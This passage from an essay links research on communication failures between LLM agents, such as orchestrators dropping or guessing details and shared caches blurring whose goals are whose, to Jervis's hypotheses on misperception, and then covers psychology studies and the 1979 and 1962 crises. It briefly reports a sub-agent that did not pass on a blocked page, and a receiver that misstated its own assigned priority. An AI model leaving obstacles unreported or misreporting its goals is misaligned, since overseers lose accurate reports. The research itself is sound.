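|---|---|---|---|
| Field holding the attached file | 0 | 29 | 2 |
| Fields required in the reply | 19 | 0 | 6 |

Omissions affected about 10 percent of all the programs, and 23 percent of those that had to read attachments. Of the 29 omissions, 24 occurred in the document-checking task. On that task, programs with the omission averaged 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44, though part of this gap arises because weaker models left the name out more often and also built worse programs. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never left it out in 18 attempts each, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did so 4 times, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 8 times. The true rate may be higher, because when the orchestrator supplied a detail only after the sub-agent had written the code, the audit counted this as the sub-agent's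 error.

The hand-off seems to be the cause. Three of the models did the same tasks in their own developers' coding tools, where one agent could both read the interface file and write the code, and none of them failed to read an attachment.

The audit can't show whether the orchestrators had an illusion of transparency, because nobody asked them what they expected the sub-agent to understand. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that weaker models lose track of details during long tasks, which would be a different problem. Researchers could test for the illusion by adapting Keysar and Henly's experiment with speakers. After the orchestrator has written its instruction, they would ask it how likely a reader with no other information is to use the right field name. Asking earlier might prompt it to add the missing name. They would then give the instruction to many fresh sub-agents and count how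 many use the right name.

### Orchestrators that fill a gap with a guess

An orchestrator can also mislead a sub-agent by adding something false. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models for lists of facts, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth rates of four countries. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, an orchestrator without web access could send questions to fresh copies of the same model that had access, and it received only their final answers. Some facts dated from before the models' training data ended and others from afterwards.

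| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One agent without web access | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web access | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator told to delegate everything | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator free to delegate or answer | 74% | 64% |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on facts old enough for the models to have learned in training, but it lowered accuracy by about 10 points on newer facts. The effect varied widely. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 89 to 35 percent when it had to delegate, and this one result accounts for more than a third of the average gap between the single agent and forced delegation on newer facts.

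In the book questions, for example, the prompt listed titles and asked for their release years without saying that they were books. Orchestrators often added what kind of work a title was when they wrote to a sub-agent. When GPT-5 had to delegate, 93 percent of these additions were right for older books and 6 percent for new ones. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told the sub-agent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song with that title. The sub-agent answered 2015, which was right for the song but wrong for the novel.

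The orchestrator could not have told the sub-agent that the title was a book, because it never knew. The user's request was ambiguous, and the orchestrator chose one reading without telling the sub-agent that there were others. Single agents also guessed wrong, but they saw the search results themselves and could revise their guesses. A sub-agent is more likely to treat the guess as part of its instructions. One that GPT-5 had sent to find a film called *The Calamity Club* came across the 2026 novel of that name three times in its search results and still answered 1913.

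Banning such additions would also block the correct ones, which help. One orchestrator named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the sub-agent find the right book.

Information also gets lost on the way back from sub-agent to orchestrator. When a website refused access to a page, a single agent could see the refusal and look elsewhere, and it answered 73 percent of the affected questions correctly. Orchestrators that had to delegate answered 54 percent correctly. The affected questions differed between setups, so the comparison is rough, but Stojanovska and colleagues could see the cause in some cases. An orchestrator told a sub-agent to use the World Bank's website. The site blocked the sub-agent, which did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

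### What a message has to contain

A sender can report its view accurately and still tell the receiver nothing useful. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. Each type is equally likely, so each agent estimates a 50 percent chance of a match, whichever type it sees. The agents learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, but they could find out whether the order is correct by sharing the connector types.

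Chu and Shen measure the loss as

reporting loss = H(Y | estimates) − H(Y | facts)

Y is the outcome the agents want to predict, and H is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. In the connector example, one bit of uncertainty remains after the agents exchange estimates and none after they exchange facts, so the loss is one bit. When the agents' evidence is independent, estimates can be enough. Suppose three sensors are each right 70 percent of the time, a fault is as likely as not before they report, and all three indicate a fault. The odds of a fault are then (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. A reader could calculate this from the three 70 percent estimates alone.

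In a test with 60 combinations of orders and products, agents gave 44 correct answers when they exchanged probabilities and 60 when they passed on the specifications. The two Qwen models in the test reported their probabilities exactly, so their errors came entirely from the format of the message. A developer who asks agents for a confidence score instead of their evidence may cause the same kind of omission.

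The sender may also not know which facts matter to the receiver. In another test, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. Each message could contain at most 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The pair gave the right answer in 74 of 100 cases when the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, and in every case when it received the code first.

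In theory, asking first saves more as the manual grows. With 1,024 entries, a message that can answer any question needs 1,024 bits, while naming the entry takes 10 bits and answering takes one. But when the experimenters packed all the entries into a compact code, asking first had no advantage for the smaller manuals, because each fitted into one message.

An agent can also answer wrongly when it has all the facts. With a compact manual of 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5-27B received everything it needed but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason. With a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, the agent holding the error code failed to send it in 32 of 50 exchanges, although it was the one thing its partner needed. But again, nobody recorded what the sender expected its partner to understand.

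### Agents that can talk back

In the hand-offs described so far, the receiver had little chance to say that it had not understood. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) studied 400 conversations in which two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had up to 30 turns to solve a puzzle together. In one puzzle, only one agent could see the map and only its partner could move. In another, the agents saw slightly different versions of a picture and had to find what was missing from each. The pairs solved 60.5 percent of the puzzles.

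Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o list the errors in every conversation and grouped the 1,621 errors by similarity. In 17.4 percent of them, the agents failed to establish common ground because their messages were ambiguous, wordy or repetitive. One agent, for example, described the missing objects as "some items near the towel". These failures appeared in 62.7 percent of the unsuccessful conversations and 42.1 percent of the successful ones. Ignoring feedback was more closely linked to the outcome, appearing in 78.5 percent of the unsuccessful conversations and 21.5 percent of the successful ones.

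The 17.4 percent figure probably overstates how often an agent assumed too much of its partner, because it includes wordy and repetitive messages, which contain too much rather than too little. The unsuccessful conversations were also longer on average, so every kind of error had more chances to occur. Hernandez and Wilson contrast the agents with people, who tend to rely too much on their own perspective. Some agents did the opposite and gave in to a partner when they had been right, although this observation comes from reading excerpts, not from a count.

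In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) tested whether models can work out what a partner knows. They used a game in which a storyteller gives a clue to a picture card and scores only if some but not all of the other players identify the card. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had both read a set of stories that the other players had not. A clue that alludes to one of these stories is ideal because only the partner should understand it.

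When the researchers told the two models that they shared the stories, Gemini's reasoning showed awareness of this 96 percent of the time and GPT-5's 91 percent. When the models weren't told, the figures fell to 5 percent for Gemini and 10 percent for GPT-5, although both could remember the last three rounds and might have worked it out from each other's clues. A model that habitually assumed others knew what it knew would have assumed the stories were shared without being told.

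When GPT-5 did not know that anyone shared the stories, it based only 20 percent of its clues on them, down from 93 percent. Gemini still used them in 83 percent of its clues, and its score as storyteller did not fall. Ahuja and colleagues think the stories just influenced Gemini's choice of clue. If so, Gemini was acting more like a role-playing model that leaks hidden facts than like one that misjudges what its partner knows.

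### Writing instructions that stand alone

Telling the orchestrator to put everything the receiver needs into the instruction is not enough. Srivastava and colleagues' orchestrators were already told to "Include relevant context", and some still left out the field name. The researchers now plan to give the sub-agent the interface specification as a file, so that the orchestrator no longer has to decide what to copy. This works only for information that somebody has already written down, so it would not preserve a remark the customer made in the interview.

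More detailed guidance has sometimes helped. When Hernandez and Wilson added six instructions to the agents' prompts, including one to describe things by several distinguishing features, the success rate rose from 60.5 to 70.5 percent. The agents received all six together, so it is unclear how much the one about description contributed.

Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report every page they could not open. On tasks involving recent growth rates, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy by 8 or 9 points, though it remained far below a single agent's. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by about the same amount.

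### Passing on the full context

If the receiver can read everything the sender has read, the sender cannot leave anything out, but the receiver has to find the relevant part itself, which can be hard. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with no message, the sender's full context, or a short message. Either a much larger Qwen model or a copy of the receiver wrote the short message. The table shows how often the receiver chose both the right action and the right thing to act on.

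| Test | No message | Full context | Short message from larger model | Short message from a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (working with code) | 63% | 29% | 78% | 57% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 89% | 90% | 65% | 92% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98% | 100% | 75% | 91% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 14% | 17% | 14% | 17% |

On the coding test, full context was much worse than no message, while a good summary helped. On the tests with tools and functions, the receiver already had nearly everything it needed, and the larger model's summaries mostly hurt performance. Some of these results come from few cases, with only 72 decisions each for ToolSandbox and τ-bench.

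The last two columns also show that messages from a copy of the receiving model do not always work best. They worked better than the larger model's messages on three tests but much worse on the coding test, where picking out the relevant code probably mattered more than a familiar style. Xie and colleagues also found cases in which the receiver recovered the right content from a message but still chose the wrong action, so a clearer message might not have prevented those errors.

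Even when the receiver copes with the full context, passing everything on gives up the savings from keeping each context short.

### Asking questions

People in ordinary conversation stop to fix a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes, according to research cited in Abbaschian (2026), *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. A chain of agents may never stop to do this. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defense ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out, because the answer seems obvious. The assistant picks the more serious reading. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order and summarizes it for the minister, who takes the firm wording as a sign of urgency.

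A question at any step would have exposed the mistake. The coding sub-agent that tried three different field names was evidently unsure, and one question to the orchestrator would have resolved its doubt. But an agent has to notice that it lacks information before it can ask for it, and in Ackerman's game, models that were not in thinking mode were often bad at noticing this.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared asking for information with volunteering it in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*. Two agents each had half the clues about where a set of objects belonged. They took turns, and an agent that sent a message could not move an object that turn. Among small models trained for the game, pairs that could only ask and answer questions generally did better than pairs that could only volunteer clues. The volunteered clues were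 often ones the partner already had or did not need. Among the setups that used written reasoning, the best-performing one let agents do both.

Success rates alone would have been misleading, though. Some models won more than 81 percent of games without communicating, because they had memorized likely patterns of moves. People who played with silent agents found them more confusing than agents that talked.

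Asking questions matters even more when the sender lacks a fact. In the business tasks, the simulated customer gave details only when asked. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65 percent of the requirements, the most of any model, while people doing the same job obtained 83 percent. When the researchers put all the requirements into the task description, the scores of Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by about 7 to 20 points, depending on the setup.

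### Predicting how the receiver will read a message

A sender could also check a message before sending it. In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) trained a program to estimate how likely a particular receiver is to misread what a message asks for. They gave 6,629 factual questions to five open-weight models and had each model choose what each question asked for. The options were the intended task, a similar task (such as naming a category instead of a particular thing), and "none of these". Error rates ranged from 1.7 percent for Qwen3.6 to 10.7 percent for Nemotron-3 Nano, though most of Nemotron's extra errors came from how it handled the last option on the list.

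Rewriting the message with the help of the program's predictions reduced misreadings from 4.2 to 2.3 percent, while an ordinary rewrite reduced them only to 3.9 percent. Nearly all the guided rewrites kept the question and added a line about the expected answer, such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer."

That line comes close to giving away the answer to the researchers' test of understanding. The effect on the task itself was smaller, with wrong answers to the questions falling from 59.3 to 58.3 percent. Receivers still answered correctly after 32 percent of misreadings. Either they were lucky in those cases or the test counted some harmless confusion as misreading.

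Information about the receiver barely reduced misreadings. Telling the program which model would read the message left the rate at 2.3 percent, because all five models had the same main weakness, and stating the expected output helped them all. In a separate experiment, the sender could first give the receiver a test question to learn more about it. The sender did so in 18 percent of cases, and misreadings fell only from 3.84 to 3.79 percent. Yang and colleagues used short questions from existing datasets, so knowledge of the receiver may matter more in a long hand-off, where the sender can leave out more.

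### Linking models' internal states

Some developers avoid written messages between agents. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to produce later text. Another copy of the model can read this cache directly, so the sender does not have to choose what to write and has one less opportunity to leave something out.

*Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) found that a model linked to its partner's cache may lose track of whose information it is. Two copies of one model, a receiver and its partner, each read a card about choosing a delivery service. The cards assigned different priorities, such as fastest delivery and highest reliability, and only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then linked the receiver to its partner's cache. The receiver gave the correct surcharge every time, so the information had arrived. But when Xu asked which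 priority it had been assigned at the start, it named its partner's in 49 percent of answers, both in Qwen3-4B and in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the link, it never named its partner's priority.

A receiver that ignored ownership would also be wrong about half the time, because Xu gave each priority to the receiver as often as to the partner. The partner's card named its owner, but this did not help. When the partner's cache counted double, the error rate rose to 96 percent in Qwen and 85 percent in Llama. In one such case, the receiver chose the most reliable plan before the link opened, but afterwards wrote that it had chosen the fastest because speed mattered most to it.

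The position of the cache matters. In the first arrangement, the partner's text occupied the same positions as the receiver's own. When Xu moved it in front of the receiver's text, the error fell to 5 percent in Qwen but remained at 43 percent in Llama. The move did not help Qwen identify its partner's priority, which it named correctly in only 13 percent of answers, down from 17 percent before.

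The receiver's answers were not a reliable warning of the confusion either. With the partner's cache at double weight, 96 percent of Qwen's answers stated that another participant's memory had been inserted into Qwen's own. The figure was 94 percent when the inserted memory was a copy of Qwen's own.

Xu tested only two small models on one kind of task, but the error could do harm if agents that work for different people shared their caches. An agent negotiating for a buyer might adopt the seller's priorities and report them as the buyer's. When the partner's priority came in a signed text message instead, neither model ever mistook it for its own, and in most answers they correctly said that it was the partner's.

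## Believing that others' actions are aimed at oneself

Jervis proposed in hypothesis 11 that a government's explanation for another state's unexpected action depends partly on whether it likes the result. If the other state does what the government wanted, the government overestimates its own part in the decision. If the action is unwelcome, the government attributes it to the other state's internal motives and overlooks anything it did itself to provoke the action. If the action harms or threatens the government, it is apt to think that the harm was the purpose.

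Jervis took an example of misplaced credit from Kennan's history of Russia's exit from the First World War. Official and unofficial American representatives in Russia protested to the new Bolshevik government about several of its actions. When the Bolsheviks changed their position, the Americans thought this was largely their own doing. Jervis's example of the opposite mistake is the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, who did not see that Hitler was acting partly on a belief that Britain was weak. Jervis thought leaders more often fail to see that the other side is afraid of them.

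Hypothesis 8 holds that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. Someone who takes every harm as deliberate will make this mistake, but Jervis also gave other reasons. One is that some officials consider it their job to suspect everyone, which may change what they notice. Hans Toch and Richard Schulte (1961) showed ambiguous pictures to police students, and the advanced students saw more violence in them than the beginners did. Jervis suggested that diplomats learn to look for aggressors in a similar way. This habit helped some British officials recognize Hitler as a danger, but before the First World War it had led the Foreign Office to overestimate German aggressiveness.

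### Why people see themselves as the cause

Jervis offered two explanations for misplaced credit: people enjoy having influence, and they know their own input into someone else's decision better than they know the other influences on it. An ambassador remembers the protests she delivered but was not in the room when the ministers argued about the harvest or the army.

Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979) found evidence for the second explanation when they asked husbands and wives separately how much of each household activity they were responsible for. In most couples, their answers added up to more than 100 percent. People overestimated their share of causing arguments as well as their share of the chores, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation.

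People know their own part best, but this does not explain why they overlook it when the result is bad. An ambassador who remembers her protests well should also suspect that they caused the next hostile act. She may not, because she never thought of them as provocative or would rather not think so. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) reviews a wider tendency to explain behavior by a person's character when the situation was responsible. For example, spectators who don't notice the poor lighting will think a basketball player who misses a shot is clumsy. A rival government's situation includes whatever one's own government has just done to it, so leaders who think they have done nothing threatening will explain the rival's hostility by its character.

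### Feeling singled out

Allan Fenigstein (1984), in *Self-Consciousness and the Overperception of Self as a Target*, asked students to estimate the chance that an experimenter had picked them, or someone else in the group, for a demonstration. They rated themselves more likely to have been picked than the other person. This is a mistake whoever was picked, because the chances across the group should total 100 percent. If ten students each put their own chance at 20 percent, the total is 200 percent.

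Fenigstein also used short stories in which another person's behavior toward the reader could have a personal or an innocent explanation. People who think a lot about how they appear to others, a trait psychologists call public self-consciousness, found the personal explanations more likely than other people did. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues (1983), in *The Egocentric Bias*, had already reported that people overestimate how much they cause others' behavior and how much it is aimed at them.

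The link with self-consciousness is not always reliable. *Self-consciousness and bias in social interaction* (1986) reports two studies of how people explain performance when they work with others. Participants high in public self-consciousness gave more egocentric explanations in the first study and in the control condition of the second. The effect disappeared when the researchers played down the role of social interaction in the performance, and unexpectedly reversed when they emphasized it.

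A person who thinks others are acting against her must first think they have noticed her. *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment* (Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky, 2000) measured how much people overestimate the attention they get. Fifteen Cornell students each put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most students would find embarrassing, and briefly entered a room where others were filling in questionnaires. They guessed that 46 percent of those present could say who was on the shirt, but only 23 percent could. Students who watched a video of the scene gave much lower estimates than the wearers, so the wearers' error did not come from a general belief that people are observant.

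Students overestimated how much others noticed them even when they weren't embarrassed. Fifteen other students chose a shirt they were happy to wear, showing Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King Jr. They guessed that 48 percent of observers would be able to identify the person on the shirt, but only 8 percent could. In a further study, 193 students held group discussions and then estimated how the others would rank them. They overestimated how much their speech errors, offensive remarks and useful contributions had stood out.

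Gilovich and colleagues also tested whether people anchor on their own experience. Some students entered the room as soon as they had put on the Manilow shirt, and others first waited alone for 15 minutes, which gave them time to get used to it. Those who went straight in guessed that 51 percent would recognize him, and those who waited guessed 37 percent. The shirt was equally visible for both groups, so the difference probably came from how conscious of it the wearers were. This means that people can also underestimate how much others notice a habit they no longer think about. Gilovich and colleagues give the example of smokers who don't realize how much their smoke bothers others.

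Wearers in the T-shirt experiments overestimated how many people had noticed them, but no one asked whether they thought those people meant them harm.

### The sinister attribution error

In *The Sinister Attribution Error*, Kramer (1994) studied how people go from believing that others are paying attention to them to believing that others are hostile. The sinister attribution error is reading malevolent motives into behavior that may be innocent. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2014), Kramer says that many people have made this error over email. He distinguishes it from overly personal construal, in which people read their own story into a situation. For example, someone who misses out on a meeting may conclude that the others discussed it and decided to exclude her.

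Kramer's first study used 204 students on a two-year MBA program, half starting their first year and half their second. They read eight stories about another student letting them down. In one, they leave the other student an urgent message about an exam and never hear back. The other student may not have received the message, or may have decided not to call. Participants rated how likely each explanation was, from 1 to 7.

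New students rated the personal explanations 3.92 on average when the other person was a second-year student and 3.33 when it was another newcomer. Second-year students rated them about 3.4 either way. Kramer had expected this, because newcomers are unsure of their standing and want to know what established members think of them. Participants who favored personal explanations also tended to be more suspicious of their fellow students in general, with a correlation of 0.56. But every group thought the innocent explanations were more likely, rating them 4.68 on average, compared with 3.53 for the personal ones.

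The stories have no correct answer, so they cannot show that the newcomers were wrong. Second-year students may really have been less willing to return a newcomer's call.

The second study did have a correct answer. Each of 56 MBA students sat in a dark room with a joystick, watching a point of light on a computer screen. Kramer told them that they were playing with five others and that anyone could move the light. While it stayed in the center, each of the six players earned one cent a second. If it moved into one player's segment of the screen, that player earned 1.5 cents a second and the others half a cent each. A player could therefore earn more by cheating, but this cut the group's total from six cents a second to four.

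In fact the joysticks did nothing and the light never moved. Small eye movements make a stationary light in a dark room seem to drift. Kramer had also told the participants that the computer might move the light at random, so they had an innocent explanation for any drift they saw.

For half of the players, a video camera with a blinking red light appeared to be recording how well they coped. For the rest, the camera had its lens cap on and pointed at the floor. During a break, half of each group wrote about the other players' motives and strategies, and half wrote about their own experience with computers. Afterwards, all of the players estimated how often the others had cheated during the task, which Kramer had said would last about 700 seconds.

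| Camera | Wrote about | Seconds others kept the light off center | Instances of cheating | Suspicion (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Computers | 385 | 35 | 3.7 |
| Off | Others' motives | 520 | 64 | 4.9 |
| On | Computers | 507 | 53 | 5.1 |
| On | Others' motives | 537 | 58 | 5.4 |

The true numbers of seconds and instances were both zero. Being watched and thinking about others' motives each made people more suspicious, though combining the two added little. Thinking about motives also made people more confident that they were right. Everyone who had been on camera said afterwards that it had not affected them.

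Even the least suspicious group blamed others for more than half of the session, so most of the error came from the game, which combined an illusion of movement with a reason to cheat. Asking people to imagine the others' strategies may also have suggested that the others had strategies. Because a player who steals from the pool is not targeting anyone in particular, the study supports hypothesis 8, that people see others as more hostile than they are, better than the self-as-target bias.

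Some people have good reason to be suspicious. *Coping With Perceived Abusive Supervision* (Lopes, Kamau and Jaspal, 2018) studied 190 British workers in a survey and an experiment. Those with abusive supervisors were more likely to take innocent events, such as colleagues laughing nearby, as signs that someone wanted to mock or hurt them. They may have been wrong about the laughter, but they had learned from experience that someone at work meant them harm.

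### What the experiments leave open about states

These experiments show that people overestimate how much others notice them, and that scrutiny and brooding can increase suspicion. Ross and Sicoly's study of couples supports the claim about misplaced credit, at least for shared work. For states, however, both hypotheses rest on cases that Jervis selected. He wrote that there "seem to be more cases" of leaders wrongly fearing a hostile move than of leaders failing to see one coming, but he did not list the cases or say how he counted them.

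Such a count would be difficult. Surprise attacks like Pearl Harbor become famous, while most needless fears leave only a few memos, so historians could easily undercount false alarms. They could also overcount them, since some feared attacks may never have come because the other side saw the defenses and gave up.

A powerful state also differs from a student in a T-shirt in that other governments really do watch it. During the Cold War, Moscow and Washington aimed much of what they did at each other. An American official who assumed that a Soviet action was aimed at the United States would often have been right, so the bias can show only in cases where that assumption was wrong.

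### Afghanistan, 1979

In the last week of December 1979, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, killed its communist ruler, Hafizullah Amin, and put Babrak Karmal in his place. Many officials in Washington saw this as a move toward the Persian Gulf. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, warned President Jimmy Carter on December 26 that a Soviet success could fulfill Moscow's old dream of direct access to the Indian Ocean. On January 4, Carter told the public that a Soviet-occupied Afghanistan was a "steppingstone to possible control over much of the world's oil supplies". Later that month he declared that the United States would use force if necessary to keep any outside power from controlling the Gulf.

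They were already thinking about the Gulf. The Shah of Iran, an American ally, had fallen early that year, and Iranian militants had been holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran since November 4. Jervis had argued in 1968 that people interpret information in light of what concerns them when they receive it.

Soviet documents released since the Cold War suggest that the leadership was thinking mainly about Afghanistan. In March 1979, after a revolt in the city of Herat, the Afghan government asked for Soviet troops and the Politburo refused. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, argued against sending them, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that doing so would wreck relations with the West. They changed their minds after Amin overthrew and killed his predecessor, whom Moscow had supported. In early December Andropov wrote to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that Amin might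 be turning toward the West. Historians have found no plan in these documents for an advance to the Gulf.

Soviet leaders, like American ones, interpreted events in Afghanistan as part of the other side's plans against them. Amin had met American diplomats, which the ruler of a poor country might do for many reasons. According to the Russian general and historian Alexander Lyakhovsky, Andropov and the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned Brezhnev of an American scheme against the Soviet Union's southern republics and of American missiles in Afghanistan. No such missiles were on their way.

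The American interpretation had some basis. Brzezinski reminded Carter that in talks with Nazi Germany in 1940, the Soviet foreign minister had claimed the area south of Baku, in the general direction of the Persian Gulf, as the center of Soviet aspirations. Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the Second World War and stayed until 1946. Airfields in western Afghanistan would bring Soviet aircraft closer to the Gulf. Many Soviet military papers remain closed, and the lack of a plan in December 1979 does not show what Moscow would have done if the occupation had gone well and Iran had collapsed.

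But the invasion was weak evidence of designs on the Gulf, because the Soviet Union might also have invaded only to keep a friendly government on its border. Kennan wrote in February 1980 that the official view ignored Afghanistan's instability and its position on the Soviet border, which suggested a defensive motive. He reached this view without hindsight or access to the Politburo's papers.

A later episode resembles the other half of hypothesis 11. In July 1979, Carter had approved a small program of non-military aid to the Afghan rebels. Officials did not present the invasion as a response to it. In 1998, when many credited the Afghan war with helping to bring down the Soviet Union, a French magazine quoted Brzezinski as saying that the administration had knowingly made an invasion more likely by providing the aid. He later disputed the magazine's account of the interview. The Politburo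 had been blaming foreign interference for the revolt since March, before the program began, so the aid probably had less influence than the quotation implies.

### When suspicion is worth its cost

Carter spoke of "possible" control of the oil, as a leader might if he thought a Soviet advance was unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. It can be sensible to act on an unlikely threat when the harm would be great, so Jervis wrote that leaders who overestimate others' hostility would not necessarily do better by correcting the tendency.

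Let p be the probability that another state's move is a real threat, M the cost of missing a real threat, and F the cost of a false alarm. A government that takes precautions pays F whenever the move was harmless, and one that does not pays M whenever the threat was real. Precautions are the cheaper choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a threat does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of a threat is above 1/21, or about 5 percent.

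Suppose the government faces 100 ambiguous moves and correctly gives each a 10 percent chance of being a threat. Taking precautions every time would lead to about 90 false alarms, which do 90 units of harm in total. Doing nothing would miss about 10 real threats, which do 200. If the government therefore takes precautions every time, a historian would count about 90 false alarms and no missed threats, even though every estimate was right. This is a serious problem for hypothesis 8, because Jervis supported it with this kind of comparison.

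The calculation changes if precautions create enemies. Suppose each false alarm has a one in five chance of turning a harmless state hostile, and that this causes a loss of 10, half that of a missed threat because the government is prepared. The average loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3. The 90 false alarms now cause a total loss of 270, compared with 200 for doing nothing, and precautions are worthwhile only when the probability of a threat is above 13 percent. Whether suspicion is justified therefore depends on how the other side will react, which leaders tend to misjudge if they think their own intentions are obvious.

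Jervis's argument also justifies only the precautions, not a belief that the other side is hostile. A leader who raises her estimate of hostility from 10 to 60 percent because missing a threat would be terrible counts that harm twice, once in her estimate and again in her decision. She will then accept measures that make sense only if hostility is much more likely than 10 percent. For example, if taking a measure against a state that isn't hostile does half as much harm as missing a threat, the measure is worthwhile only when the probability of hostility is above 33 percent.

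Psychologists can measure a low threshold for suspicion separately from a poor ability to tell who is dangerous. *Mistrust and negative self‐esteem* reports a test in which people judged whether faces were trustworthy. Those with more paranoid beliefs wrongly distrusted more of the trustworthy faces but wrongly trusted fewer of the untrustworthy ones, which is what a lower threshold would produce. They were also slightly worse at telling the two kinds of face apart. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2 for the threshold and 0.1 for the ability. A lower threshold can be sensible where misplaced trust does serious harm, as Kramer thought it did in highly political organizations, but being worse at telling whom to trust has no such advantage.

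## Seeing a rival as more centrally directed than it is

According to Jervis's hypothesis 9, governments assume too readily that the other side's leaders chose a harmful act as deliberate policy. An observer can make this error, called perceived centralization, even when the imagined plan is aimed at somebody else.

Outsiders usually see what a government does, but not the bargaining, muddle and disobedience behind it. They look for a purpose that would make sense of the whole policy, although, as Jervis pointed out, they know that such an explanation would not work for their own government. They also dislike leaving an incident unexplained, so they treat accidents as part of the pattern. Jervis cited Nathan Leites's *A Study of Bolshevism* (1953) for the view that Soviet leaders took this to an extreme, holding as doctrine that nothing was accidental.

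Hypothesis 10 is that outsiders take the position of another state's foreign ministry for that of the whole government, because they deal mostly with the ministry. In 1918 the Allies wrongly thought Japan was ready to send troops to Siberia without American consent. Their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, Motono Ichiro, who was in the minority in Tokyo that favored doing so. In the 1930s, foreign governments that asked German diplomats about Nazi policy often got wrong answers, since many of them did not know Hitler's plans or did not like them.

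A government can also overestimate its control of its own agents. This is one way an action can fail to convey the intended message, as in hypothesis 7. In the late 1880s Germany and the United States were rivals in Samoa. Leaders in both capitals were trying to settle the dispute, but their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. In early 1889, for example, the German consul declared martial law, and Bismarck disavowed him. Leaders on each side tended to assume that their own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Each side therefore thought its own policy was friendly and could not see why the other found it hostile.

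Jervis found the same error outside diplomacy. In labor disputes, managers may think the union's international office is directing the local branch, while the local branch may think company headquarters is directing the managers. In the US House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tended to see the other party as more disciplined and united than their own.

The House example shows an error without any measurement of party discipline. The two parties cannot each be more united than the other, so at least one group of members was wrong. The error may have causes besides members seeing less of the other party's quarrels. Members notice their opponents' unity most when it defeats them, and party leaders who want more loyalty have a reason to say that the other side already has it.

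### The U-2 over Cuba

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On October 26 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent Kennedy a private letter that seemed to offer to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. A public letter the next morning added a demand that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Later that day Kennedy's advisers learned that a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

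Soviet officers in Havana decided to fire. Their orders were to hold fire unless attacked, but some commanders thought this allowed them to shoot if they sensed an attack coming, according to the history website HistoryNet. Lieutenant General Stepan Grechko, who was responsible for air defense, and Major General Leonid Garbuz watched the plane circle for more than an hour. They tried to call the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, but an aide said he was unavailable. Only Pliyev had authority to order a launch, according to Christopher Klein of History.com, but Grechko gave the order without him.

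In Washington, Kennedy and his advisers took the shooting as a decision by the Soviet leadership. In the transcripts that Bundy and Blight (1987) published in *October 27, 1962*, Kennedy asked how to reconcile Khrushchev's letter of the night before with "the change of orders". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, called it a change of pattern and said he did not know the reason. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department said that an undisciplined Cuban gun crew might open fire, but that it was "not any accident" when "a SAM-site and a Russian crew" did so (a SAM is a surface-to-air missile). Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser on Soviet affairs, linked the shooting to the new demand about Turkey: "They've upped the price, and they've upped the action."

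Johnson was right that the crew had fired on purpose, but he wrongly inferred that Moscow had ordered it. He overlooked the possibility that a general in Havana had decided on his own. Others in the group could imagine an officer acting that way. Vice President Lyndon Johnson worried aloud that "some crazy Russian captain" might pull a trigger, but he was talking about the risks of further reconnaissance flights.

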